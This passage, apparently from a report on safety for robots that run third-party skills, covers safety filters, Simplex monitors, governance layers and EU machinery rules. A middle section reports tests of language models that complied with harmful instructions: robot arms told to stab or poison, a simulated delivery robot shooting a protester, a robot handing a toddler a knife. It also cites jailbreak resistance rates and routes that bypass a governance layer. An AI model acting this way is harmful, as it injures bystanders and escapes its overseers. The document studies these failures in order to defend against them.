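More recent work combines ranking with weakening. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) describes a controller that arranges its "slacks", or allowances for breaking a rule, in tiers by priority. Its rulebook has 25 rules. Avoiding other vehicles is on level 9, and limits on jerky driving and sideways acceleration are on level 1. Yielding to traffic with priority is also on level 1, which many people would dispute. Two other rules, on turn signals and lane selection, are placeholders that the software never counts as broken.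 A care home told that its robot follows ranked rules should therefore ask how the robot checks each one.

Rulebooks suit skill stores fairly well because a platform maker can assign each new rule to a level without comparing it with every other rule, though somebody still has to choose the level.

### Finding out in time

The robot would not need any of these methods for the tray if it had slowed down earlier. Control engineers have studied how to tell whether a system can meet several limits at once. They often use control barrier functions, which turn a safety limit, such as a minimum distance, into a condition on the robot's next command.

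*Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames, 2025) defines a set of such conditions as compatible if at least one command satisfies all of them. For the robot at 1 m/s, let u be the braking rate. The give-way skill requires u − 2.5 ≥ 0 and the tray skill requires 1 − u ≥ 0. The left-hand sides add up to −1.5, but two numbers that are both at least zero can't have a negative sum, so no braking rate satisfies both conditions. This test generalizes to any number of conditions of this kind.

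Cohen and colleagues also prove that some limits never conflict. If a robot can control several quantities independently, it can always keep each one between a lower and an upper bound. However, the proof assumes no limit on the robot's commands. Real motors have limited strength, and the tray skill's cap on braking also limits the commands, so the proof doesn't cover this example.

Yang and He (2026) include such limits in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*. They calculate the margin that the best available command leaves on the tightest condition. If this margin is negative, the conditions conflict. For the tray robot at speed v, the margin is (1 − v²/0.4)/2, which is 0.19 m/s² at 0.5 m/s, about zero at 0.63 m/s and −0.75 m/s² at 1 m/s. A robot that tracked the margin while speeding up would have a warning well before the conflict.

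Their controller predicts the margin half a second ahead for nine possible commands. Among the commands that keep enough margin, it picks the one closest to the original command. If none keeps enough, it picks the one with the largest margin. The researchers tested it on four simulated drones that had to stay within radio range without colliding. In an easy task, it never intervened. In all 20 runs of a hard task, an ordinary controller reached a point where no command satisfied every condition. The new controller acted one to two seconds earlier and completed all 20 runs.

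The runs were small variations on one scenario, and looking half a second ahead can't rule out a later conflict. In another test, each condition could still be met alone when they became impossible to meet together, so a robot that checked its skills separately would have had no warning.

A platform maker could run this kind of check using only the numbers in the two skills' contracts, without access to either skill's internals. The layer that applies the result while the robot moves would have to be built separately.

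### Who may rank the rules

All these methods require someone to choose a ranking, a bound or a scale, and that choice can move risk from one person to another. In the organ-delivery experiment, the researchers allowed the drone to land later but not to deliver later. This favors the patient but puts people under the flight path at greater risk from a drone with an empty battery.

A robot in a care home could face a similar choice. It is bringing an inhaler to a resident who is having an asthma attack. Another resident, who uses a walking frame, is ahead of it in the corridor and needs three minutes to reach their room. The fetching skill has to deliver within two minutes, but the give-way skill has to keep 1 m away from people, and overtaking would leave only 0.6 m.

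Each developer knows best what its own limit is for, such as whether 1 m prevents falls or only makes people more comfortable. But neither should be able to rank its own rule first. Customers will blame the skill that failed, so both developers have a reason to do this, and if both do, the robot has two top rules and no way to choose between them. The developers also never considered each other's skills. They can, however, usefully state how far each requirement can be relaxed and what is likely to happen beyond that point.

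The platform maker can see every skill's requirements and knows how quickly the robot stops. A common ranking would also give developers something stable to test against. In the corridor, the platform maker could set an absolute minimum distance of 0.5 m and a low speed near people. But it can't know how urgently this resident needs this inhaler, and it might rank its own skills above competitors' skills.

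The care home, as operator, knows its residents and corridors, so it could decide in advance that delivering emergency medicine justifies passing somebody slowly at 0.6 m. Chu and colleagues likewise leave priorities and bounds to the drone's operator or user. However, a home also saves money when its robot moves faster, so it might gradually extend the emergency exception to routine deliveries such as lunch.

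Smart-home researchers often leave the decision to the user. Chi and colleagues show the householder any conflicts when an app is installed, and Marghalani and colleagues require a person to approve every repair. Trimananda and colleagues suggest letting users set priorities. Leaving the decision to the user is reasonable when the person who chooses also bears the consequences. Here, the resident with asthma would understandably choose speed, but that would put the resident with the walking frame at risk of a fall.

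A person near the robot may never have agreed to its presence, and the law is the best way to protect them from everyone else's priorities. A law could establish that no delivery justifies knocking somebody over, but legislation would be too slow and too general for setting the robot's clearance in a particular corridor at 0.6 m or 1 m.

These arguments favor dividing the decision. The law and the platform maker should set limits that nobody else can loosen, and the operator should rank the remaining rules for its own building. Users should decide only where the risk is mainly their own. If the minimum distance were 0.5 m, the robot could overtake slowly and deliver the inhaler, but if it were 1 m, the robot would have to wait and call a nurse at once.

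The main objection to a fixed minimum is that it will sometimes be wrong, and a patient could die while the robot waits behind somebody who was in no danger. Stopping isn't always safe. Ozmen and colleagues make a similar point about security software that might keep a door locked during a fire. But if the robot could ignore the minimum whenever its planner detected an emergency, the bystander's protection would depend on the planner detecting emergencies correctly. A care home should therefore let a robot carry emergency medicine only if staff can bring it just as quickly when the robot has to stop.

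## Limits enforced while the robot runs

A minimum distance of 0.5 m protects a resident only if the robot keeps it whichever skill is in control. This requires runtime enforcement, which means checking each skill's commands while the robot is working and changing or stopping them where needed. The platform maker assumes that any skill could be faulty or hostile and sets limits that hold even then. The maker doesn't need to know which skills the care home will install, but the robot needs a safe action to take when a skill exceeds a limit.

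### A simple controller that takes over

In the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 article by Sha, a simple controller supervises a complex one. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists three parts: a high-performance controller without any guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which of them drives the machine. On the care-home robot, the installed skill would be the untrusted controller:

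1. The fetching skill asks to walk forward at 1 m/s.
2. The monitor calculates where the robot could be by the next check, and whether the safe controller could still keep it out of danger from there.
3. If so, the robot carries out the skill's command.
4. If not, the monitor cuts the skill off and the safe controller brakes.
5. The skill gets control back once the robot has a comfortable margin again.

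Suppose the safe controller can stop the robot within 0.2 m when it is moving at 1 m/s, and the robot moves up to 0.05 m between checks. To stay 0.5 m from somebody who is standing still, the robot has to switch to the safe controller while the person is at least 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.75 m away.

As with a safeguard in a behavior tree, the proof needs no information about the untrusted skill. It also covers much less software than the skill contains. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller doesn't have to do the advanced controller's job, so it can just brake.

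Engineers first used Simplex to test new controllers on dangerous machines and to update control software while it was running. Aerospace engineers have since used it for flight control and spacecraft. A skill store similarly updates a robot's software when a developer releases a new version of a skill.

A cautious proof makes the robot less useful. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the untrusted controller gets only as much freedom as the proven safe region allows. If engineers can prove only that gentler braking will stop the robot within 0.5 m, the monitor has to take over at 1.05 m, which in a narrow corridor would happen nearly every time somebody passed. Jäger and colleagues calculate the safe region for current conditions and switch between several safe controllers,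 which kept a mobile robot safe when they injected faults.

### A filter that corrects the command

Simplex either accepts a skill's command or discards it. A safety filter changes the command as little as it can. At every step it solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_skill‖² over u, subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x)

Here u_skill is the command the skill sends, u is the command the robot carries out, and x is the state of the robot and its surroundings. The function h measures the safety margin, and the robot is in the safe set when h(x) ≥ 0. Its rate of change under command u is ḣ, and α is a positive number that sets how quickly the robot may use up its margin. The filter picks the command closest to u_skill that doesn't shrink the margin too fast. The smaller the margin, the more slowly the robot must use it up, and at zero the margin can't shrink at all. If a command that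 meets this limit always exists, h is called a control barrier function. Engineers also use control barrier functions to test whether several limits conflict.

For the minimum distance, h = d − 0.5, where d is the distance to the person in metres. If the robot walks at speed u towards a stationary person, then ḣ = −u. With α = 1 per second, the condition becomes u ≤ d − 0.5. When the fetching skill commands 1 m/s, the filter allows it at 2 m, reduces it to 0.7 m/s at 1.2 m, and stops the robot at 0.5 m. If the person walks towards the robot at 0.8 m/s, the condition at 1.2 m is u ≤ 0.7 − 0.8, so the robot has to back away at 0.1 m/s.

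The filter in this example starts to act at 1.5 m and never brakes harder than the tray skill's limit of 1 m/s². The Simplex monitor would wait until 0.75 m and then brake at 2.5 m/s², spilling the tea. But the filter works only if the robot detects the person early. If a resident steps out of a doorway 1.2 m ahead, the filter requires an instant drop from 1 to 0.7 m/s, which no real robot can achieve. Engineers therefore have to add the motors' limits to the filter's conditions, and then there may be no command that satisfies them all.

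For a robot arm, h can be the distance between an obstacle and an ellipsoid drawn around the arm, according to *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026). *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes these filters as fast to compute and reports that researchers have added them to vision-language-action policies. The filter changes a policy's output without modifying the policy itself, so it also works on a sealed skill from a store.

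Jäger and colleagues note that filters can introduce chattering, in which the command switches rapidly back and forth. According to *Intervention-Robust VLA*, a correction can also take a learned policy outside the situations in its training demonstrations. The paper proposes training on more varied demonstrations. A tray policy that was never slowed down in training might respond badly when the filter slows it. Its developer should therefore run the 3,000 trips with the platform maker's filter on, because a success rate measured without it is weak evidence about the robot the care home will use.

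### Limits outside an add-on's reach

Industrial robot arms already keep some limits where add-on software can't change them. On Universal Robots' current arms, the person who installs the arm sets maximum values for joint speed, tool speed, force, momentum and stopping distance. These settings are password-protected and separate from the program that runs the task. A dedicated safety system monitors the arm's movement and stops the arm if it exceeds a limit. A gripper's software can request slower movement, but it can't raise the maximum. The arm also displays a short code calculated from the settings, so an inspector can see whether anybody has changed them.

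Engineers call such a function safety-rated when they have shown that its dangerous failures are rare enough. The usual level for these arms allows each function fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. By comparison, a tray skill that fails once in 1,000 two-minute trips fails about once every 33 hours of operation.

The same design would suit a humanoid's hands but is harder to apply to its whole body, because a robot that stumbles may have to swing an arm or a leg quickly to stay upright. A speed limit low enough to protect a bystander from that arm could make the robot fall on them. These limits also cover only how the robot moves, so the arm's safety system applies the same ones whether the gripper is holding a sponge or a knife.

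### A layer that admits, checks and interrupts

Simplex monitors and filters work on individual movements. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) adds a governance layer that works on whole skills. The planner can only propose a skill, and the governance layer controls whether it runs.

When the planner sends a request to fetch a cup from the lounge, the layer first checks whether the fetching skill is registered, has the permissions it needs, and is allowed to run in this kind of place. It then compares the specific request with the rules. It can allow the request, refuse it, refer it to a person, or modify it, for example by lowering the grip force and speed because people share the room. While the skill runs, a watcher compares sensor readings with the rules and can interrupt the skill. If somebody walks into the robot's area, the layer pauses the skill. After a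 failure, the layer can retry, return the robot to a safe position, or ask a person to take over. It logs every decision.

The team tested the layer on a simulated arm with a mobile base, using six skills, four settings with different rules, and 1,000 randomized trials. Half of the trials included a request that broke the rules, such as a request to enter a forbidden zone. In the other half, a problem arose during the task, such as too much force or a person coming close.

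| | No layer | Checks before the skill starts | Full governance layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorized actions intercepted | 0% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Violations detected while a skill ran | 0% | 0% | 61.3% |
| Unsafe continuation after a violation | 100% | 100% | 22.2% |
| Successful recovery from a failure | 33.4% | 32.0–38.3% | 90.7% |

The middle column covers two simpler systems that the team modeled on published ones. These systems intercepted exactly as many unauthorized actions as the full layer, so the full layer's added benefit comes after a skill starts. The full layer refused none of the 493 permitted requests, but the researchers warn that permitted and forbidden requests were unusually easy to tell apart in the simulation.

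The 61.3% detection rate is weak evidence of how well a real watcher would do. Qin and colleagues set the watcher's chance of noticing each violation at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in the four settings. These average 0.60, so the result largely reflects those choices. The researchers acknowledge the risk of circularity and respond by varying the sensitivity from 0 to 1, which raised detection from 0% to 96.4%. This confirms that detection in the simulator depends on the chosen sensitivity, but nobody has measured the sensitivity of a real watcher, such as a camera in a corridor.

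The 22.2% unsafe continuation rate is also lower than it should be. With its sensitivity set to zero, the watcher detected nothing, yet the rate was 79.6%, compared with 100% for the systems without one. In the main experiment, the watcher missed 38.7% of violations, but only 22.2% counted as unsafe continuation. The most likely explanation is that three of the four settings ignored people coming close, and the simulation didn't count an ignored person as a danger. Those cases would make up about 12.5% of all violations, which is most of the 16.5-point gap.

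Overall, the watcher detected a person coming too close in only 24.8% of cases. The rate must have been much higher in the setting designed for shared spaces, because only that setting checked for people. A care home would depend on somebody having selected it. The whole experiment took place in simulation.

The permission test of AEROS, the same team's earlier architecture, has a similar weakness. Qin and colleagues report no false acceptances in 1,800 checks. The checks covered 18 kinds of request, such as a skill asking to use a blocked knife, each repeated 100 times. The rules are fixed, so repeating a request always gives the same result, and the researchers describe the outcome as true by construction. The test shows that they programmed the 18 cases correctly, but it doesn't establish a failure rate for requests they didn't test.

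### A proof that assumes one route to the motors

Qin and colleagues also prove by contradiction that no request can bypass the governance layer. By design, the only route from the planner to the motors runs through both checks, so any request that reaches the motors must have passed them.

The logic is sound, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption that commands have only one route to the motors. A real robot may have others, such as a remote control, a maintenance port, or a programming interface that accepts motor commands directly. A skill that runs on the same computer as the base software might also exploit a fault to send its own commands. The team checked 240,000 logged decisions and found no bypass, but the logs came from the governance layer itself, so a command that bypassed the layer might not appear in them.

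A platform maker can design the robot so that every motor command must pass through the governance layer. For example, the motor controllers could reject any command without a digital signature from that layer, and testers could then attack every port to see whether an unsigned command gets through. The guarantee to the care home should list the routes the testers tried.

Even with one route, the proof shows only that the layer checks every request, and a check can be wrong. In the experiment, 17 of 507 unauthorized requests passed both checks and went ahead.

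### Checking what a plan means

A robot can obey speed and distance limits while following a plan that makes no sense. RoboGuard, a system from researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, checks the plans that a language model makes for a robot. A second language model, which doesn't receive the user's request, uses a map of the surroundings to turn general safety rules into specific formal ones. For example, "don't block emergency exits" might become a rule about one particular door. A program then checks the plan against these rules and changes it where it breaks them. Qin and colleagues report that RoboGuard cut the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5%.

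Their experiment doesn't test RoboGuard fairly, because the "RoboGuard-style" system they built repeats the permission check with speed and force limits that are 10–15% stricter, and doesn't appear to use a language model to interpret the rules. But a check on plans does have the weakness they describe, because it can't respond to a resident who steps in front of the robot after it has set off.

Google DeepMind calls this kind of protection semantic safety. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. In July 2026 the company released ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that measures whether a planner refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is unsure. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, calls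 the new planner the company's safest so far, but gives no scores.

The next release, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, came in November with a figure for jailbreak resistance. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. This is a strong result, but if each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who can keep trying is more likely than not to succeed within about 139 attempts.

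The earlier tests on a two-armed robot showed that a jailbreak is often unnecessary. In September 2026 the testing group Robocurve published RoboHarm, in which three models controlled real robot arms and received five plainly harmful instructions, 20 times each. 凤凰网's *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attempted the task in 97% of trials and completed it in about 60%. Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 80% and completed 34%. The third model, MolmoAct2, never refused but completed only 6%, so it did little harm mainly because it was clumsy. Popular AI's *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (2026) reports 22 refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model refusing one task. Fable therefore refused one instruction all 20 times and never refused the other four.

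Newer models may do better. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) put models in charge of a simulated delivery robot armed with a gun. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the entrance in 21 of 30 runs, while Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. Differences this large are another reason to name the planner's exact model in any guarantee.

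A semantic check can also work on single actions. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) studies a filter that takes a rule in ordinary language, which a care home manager could write without a programmer. A learned model uses the camera image and the rule to predict whether a proposed action will break the rule. If so, a learned backup takes over. The arrangement resembles Simplex, but its monitor and backup are both neural networks, so it lacks the proof that made Simplex attractive.

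### A hot drink for a toddler

Suppose a visiting toddler reaches for a cup of hot tea, and the robot hands it over slowly and gently, well within its speed and force limits. The 0.5 m minimum distance would have prevented this, but it would also prevent the robot from handing anything to anybody. Handing over drinks is part of the robot's job, and *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes hypothetical care-home robots that do this with coffee. The platform maker therefore has to make an exception for handovers, which also allows the robot to give the toddler the tea.

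*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, uses nearly the same case, a hot coffee and a child, as an example of the common sense its benchmark tests. A model can have this knowledge and still fail to apply it. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (2026), Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. In text the models were nearly always harmless, but when they controlled a simulated robot they often misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so the rate in real homes would be different.

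The platform maker can handle part of this problem with a measurement. If the robot's hand has a temperature sensor, the base software can prevent the robot from handing anyone a cup above, say, 50°C and make it put the cup on a high table instead. This protects the toddler without the robot having to recognise one. The rule is inconvenient for a resident who can't reach the table, and it doesn't cover other hazards, such as a cup of pills. A platform maker could reasonably write such rules for the most common serious dangers and rely on the planner for the rest, as long as it tells the care home which dangers the rules cover.

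### A person the sensors miss

A safety filter calculates its margin from the obstacles the robot detects. If the camera misses a resident in a dark coat, the filter computes a large d and lets the robot keep walking at 1 m/s.

A second detector helps if it fails for different reasons. If two detectors each miss one person in 100 and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same person only about once in 10,000. Two copies of the same neural network would probably both miss the person in the dark coat, so the rate would stay near one in 100. *GURU* reports the same concern about identical software in nuclear plants, where the established defence is to use different designs. For the robot, a camera and a laser scanner would be a better pair than two cameras. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the Simplex idea to perception, so that learned and safety-oriented components can work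 together to detect obstacles.

Some limits work even when the robot fails to detect a person. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a robot that always walks at 0.5 m/s hits an undetected person with a quarter of the energy it would have at 1 m/s. A force limit also helps, but only after contact, and a light push may be enough to make a resident with a walking frame fall. Such limits can reduce the harm from a missed detection, but the care home should still ask the platform maker how often the robot misses people in corridors like its own.

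### A robot that falls without power

Cutting the power is usually a safe way to stop an industrial arm, because brakes hold its joints in place. A walking robot needs its motors to stay upright, so cutting the power can make it fall. If a 50 kg robot has its centre of mass 0.8 m above the floor, a fall releases about 50 × 9.8 × 0.8 = 390 joules, as much as a 5 kg weight dropped from 8 m.

A walking robot has to take another step to stop in mid-stride. In the simplest model of walking, a robot moving at speed v with its centre of mass at height z has to plant a foot v√(z/g) ahead of its centre of mass to come to rest above that foot, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a speed of 1 m/s and a height of 0.8 m, this distance is 1 × √(0.8/9.8), or about 0.29 m. The robot can halt sooner by planting the foot further ahead, but it then tips backwards and has to step again. A guarantee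 that it will stop within 0.2 m therefore depends on free floor in front of the robot and often behind it.

The main advantage of Simplex is that its safe controller is supposed to be simple enough to verify. Humanoids undermine this advantage because their safe controller has to include the balance software, which may be among the most complex parts of the robot. Engineers can verify some of that software, but they have to rely on tests for the rest.

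A governance layer that stops everything when it crashes has the same problem. Qin and colleagues chose that default and acknowledge that it could cause failures when timing is critical. On a walking robot, the platform maker should define "stop" to mean that the skill loses control while the balance software keeps running. The robot can then stand still, or kneel before it switches off. Parada writes that Google's planner can bring a robot to a safe stop when somebody comes too close. The same release controls a walking humanoid, but the announcement doesn't describe what a safe stop involves for that robot.

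If the balance software itself is faulty, cutting the power may still be the best option, and everyone needs to be out of the robot's reach when it falls. A care home that only needs drinks delivered could avoid most of this problem by choosing a robot with a wide wheeled base.

### Needless stops and missed people

Every monitor needs a threshold for how much evidence of danger is enough to stop the robot. If somebody comes close on 50 of every 1,000 trips, a detector that detects 95% of these people and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other trips misses 2.5 people and causes 47.5 needless stops. A more sensitive setting might detect 99% but raise false alarms on 20% of the other trips, which means 0.5 missed people and 190 needless stops. That is about 71 more needless stops for each additional person detected. At ten seconds per stop, they add about 12 minutes of delay, which is worth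 accepting if the robot might otherwise knock a resident over.

If a missed person is H times as bad as a needless stop, the robot should stop whenever the probability that somebody is in danger exceeds 1/(1 + H). With H = 1,000, the threshold is about 0.1%. The experiment by Qin and colleagues doesn't help anyone choose a setting, because they report no false-alarm rate for the watcher, and without one maximum sensitivity always looks best. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) studies the choice more directly, by leaving a learned policy unchanged and varying the filter's safety margin and what the robot does after an intervention.

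Besides delaying the robot, a hard stop can spill the tea or unbalance the robot, and a robot stopped in a doorway blocks people's way. Staff who see 190 false alarms a month will also start to ignore them, and may ask for a less sensitive setting. The platform maker can reduce these problems by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. If the robot slows to 0.3 m/s on a faint sign of a person and stops only on a clear one, most false alarms cause a delay of a few seconds without spilling the tea, and the care home has less reason to turn the sensitivity down.

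## Certifying a part and certifying the whole robot

A care home can't test a robot's safety filter or measure how often its camera misses people, so it will want a certificate from somebody who has done both. Some engineers think an assessor can judge only the assembled robot, with its skills installed, in the place where it will work. Others think assessors can certify the parts separately if the rules for connecting them are strict enough. Skill stores depend on separate certification, because nobody will assess every combination of skills as a new machine.

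### A lander whose parts worked

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes the strongest case for judging a system as a whole in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). One of her examples is Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. When the lander unfolded its legs during the descent, their sensors probably gave a brief signal that looked like touchdown. Engineers knew the legs could do this, so the legs hadn't failed. The software then most likely shut down the engines, as its designers intended when it received a touchdown signal, and the lander fell the last 40 metres.

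Leveson argues that safety means avoiding losses, such as deaths, and that a part's contribution to a loss depends on what surrounds it. An assessor can measure how reliably a valve opens, but can't tell whether the valve is safe without knowing what flows through it and what happens if it sticks. A part's reliability therefore doesn't determine its safety. For example, in a corridor with a ramp, a tray skill that never abandons a delivery may be more dangerous than one that sometimes does.

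On this view, the assessor should start with the losses to prevent, work out how the whole system could cause them, and only then set limits for the parts. In Leveson's method, the assessor looks for four kinds of unsafe command. Even with brakes that work perfectly, the robot could fail to brake for a resident, brake when doing so would spill hot tea, brake too late, or release the brakes before the resident has passed.

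This argument shows that test results for an isolated part can't establish that a robot is safe. It doesn't rule out certifying a part under stated conditions, and Leveson's method even produces limits that a supplier could test separately. The disagreement is mostly about whether anyone can list those conditions in advance. An engineer who knows the chemical plant can probably do this for a valve, but the developer of a tray skill doesn't know which buildings, robots or other skills it will meet.

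### What the robot standards cover

ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, divides the safety work between two companies. Part 1 is for the robot's maker. Its third and current edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, dates from February 2025. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the previous edition required only a few safety functions and the new one requires more than 20. The new edition also adds cybersecurity requirements.

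Part 2 is for the integrator, the company that combines the robot with tools, workpieces and a program for a particular job. The integrator's duties cover the robot from design to disposal, including any misuse the integrator could reasonably foresee. IDEC, a supplier of industrial controls, explains that an assessor can approve only the complete application as "collaborative", meaning suitable for work beside people. The application includes the task program, and a skill is roughly a task program, so installing one changes what the integrator assessed. An add-on approval such as UR+ doesn't replace this assessment.

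A care home usually has no integrator, and ISO 10218 wouldn't cover its robot anyway. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. Other standards come closer to covering the robot, but none covers it fully.

| Standard | Subject | Status | Gap for the care-home humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots and their applications | Both parts revised in 2025 | Excludes service robots |
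| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots | A broader replacement was in draft in 2025 | Predates walking humanoids as commercial products |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that balance actively | Drafting was under way in 2025 | Industrial use only |
| ISO 22166-1:2021 | Modules for service robots | Published, with later parts on describing modules | Not a safety standard |

ISO 13482 covers robots that fetch and carry, devices that help a person move, and machines that carry people. It requires the manufacturer to assess the hazards of the robot's intended tasks, which favors whole products with a fixed purpose. Certifiers have applied the standard to Panasonic's Resyone, a care bed with a section that converts into a wheelchair.

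ISO 25785-1 addresses the risk that a humanoid may fall when it loses power. ISO 22166 comes closest to covering a skill store, because it sets out how developers should describe hardware and software modules so that others can combine them. It also gives guidance on applying existing safety standards to modules. But a skill could follow ISO 22166, connect to the robot correctly and still be dangerous.

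### Europe's new rules for machines

Standards are mostly voluntary, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, is binding from 20 January 2027. It largely follows the whole-machine approach. The manufacturer has to assess how the machine's components affect each other and what risks expected software updates could create. For most machines, the manufacturer can do this assessment itself and apply the CE mark, which declares that the machine meets EU requirements.

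The regulation also covers separate parts. Software counts as a safety component if its purpose is to protect people, a company sells it separately, its failure would endanger somebody, and the machine can function without it. The skill for giving way to people seems to meet this definition, so its developer would need to assess it and give it a CE mark. The tray skill doesn't meet it, since its purpose is to carry things, even though it could scald a resident. The developer of the protective skill therefore has more duties than the developer of the tray skill, and whoever is responsible for the whole robot has to deal with the risk of scalding.

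An outside body must assess safety functions that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It can examine the design and a sample, audit the company's quality system, or inspect a single machine. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A neural network that stops learning before it is sold doesn't evolve in the ordinary sense, but Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that it counts because its behavior evolved during training.

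Intertek has an interest in this reading, since testing companies earn money from assessments. It fits the rule's purpose fairly well, because a frozen network is as hard to inspect as one that is still learning, but it fits the wording poorly. Experts drafting the EU's official guide haven't settled the question. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) mentions a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reported in November that the group still hadn't fully approved that text. The official guide won't be binding, so a court may have to decide.

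If the give-way skill uses ordinary code and a laser scanner, it probably falls under a less strict rule for devices that detect people. Its developer can then assess it without an outside body, but only by following official standards that cover every relevant requirement. In April, the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) recorded concerns that existing standards only partly cover the AI and cybersecurity requirements.

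Some of the technical requirements would help the buyer of a robot with skills. The robot has to identify the software it needs to operate safely and keep evidence of changes to its software. It must also be able to keep a log of safety-software versions for five years. After an accident, investigators could use the log to find out whether version 1.2 or 1.3 of the give-way skill was installed.

Other requirements fit skill stores or humanoids poorly. A self-evolving control system must not take the robot beyond its "defined task and movement space", but people use a skill store to add tasks. After a normal stop, the machine must cut the power to the motors concerned, which could make a humanoid fall. The regulation allows the power to stay on if the stop is monitored and there is an operational reason, and a standing humanoid would presumably need that exception.

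### When installing a skill makes the care home a manufacturer

A change to a machine after its sale, including a change of software, is a "substantial modification" if it meets three conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
- The change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- The machine now needs new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

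Whoever makes such a modification legally becomes the manufacturer and has to assess the affected machine, prepare the technical documents and declare that it meets the requirements. Private owners who modify a robot for their own use are exempt, but a care home isn't.

| New skill | Is installing it a substantial modification? |
| --- | --- |
| Carries trays within limits the manufacturer assessed | No, because the manufacturer foresaw it |
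| Lifts loads that could tip the robot, which the manufacturer didn't foresee | Yes, if the robot needs extra measures to stay stable |
| Performs an unforeseen dance with wide arm swings | Yes, if the safety control system needs changes for a new protective device |
| Fetches any object, including knives, which the manufacturer didn't foresee | Perhaps not, even though it creates a serious hazard |

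The last case is the most worrying. A guard can keep people away from a moving arm, but it isn't an obvious remedy for a robot that hands a child a knife. A new skill that doesn't require the kind of protection in the definition isn't a substantial modification, however dangerous it is. The regulation does leave room to argue that a filter on the planner's decisions is a protective device.

The regulation also doesn't settle who makes the modification when a nurse presses "Install". The developer wrote the skill, the store delivered it, and the care home chose it. The care home seems the most natural answer because it changed its own robot, but it is the party least able to produce the documents.

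The platform maker can avoid this outcome by foreseeing a class of skills and assessing it in advance. The class might be any skill that carries up to 3 kg at no more than 0.5 m/s while the give-way skill is active. Installing a skill within those limits wouldn't be a substantial modification, and the platform maker would remain responsible for the assessment. A company that runs a skill store would find it hard to argue that it never expected customers to install skills, although it could say it didn't foresee a particular one.

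Official guidance on substantial modification is late. By April 2026, the group writing the guide had discussed the topic at two meetings and reported slow progress. The German industrial supplier item recommends using existing aids in the meantime, such as a German labour ministry paper written for the older rules. Compensation for injuries raises separate legal questions.

### How the AI Act now applies to machinery

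The EU's AI Act was originally going to apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery, alongside the Machinery Regulation. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until official machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

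In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that this leaves workers without guaranteed protection for two years. They describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognize a person, and the driver has no record that would show why. They also point out that a standard can't create a protection that the law doesn't require.

The delay is a fair complaint, but moving machinery out of the AI Act isn't its main cause, because the same amendment postponed the Act's high-risk rules to 2 August 2028 for other products too. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation requires some learning safety systems to record their decisions and keep the data for a year, but only to show national authorities that the machine complies. The forklift driver would have no right to see these records under this rule, and neither would a resident knocked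 over by a robot.

Ståhl and Romani also warn against narrowing the term "safety component" further. Under the amended AI Act, whether a component has a safety function depends on the purpose its provider gives it, and a component meant only for convenience has none. A developer might therefore describe a give-way skill as a comfort feature to avoid having it classed as a safety component. The AI Act's definition partly prevents this because it also includes components whose failure would endanger people. That test might also cover the tray skill, which the Machinery Regulation's narrower definition seems to leave out.

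### Insulin pumps, sensors and software from different makers

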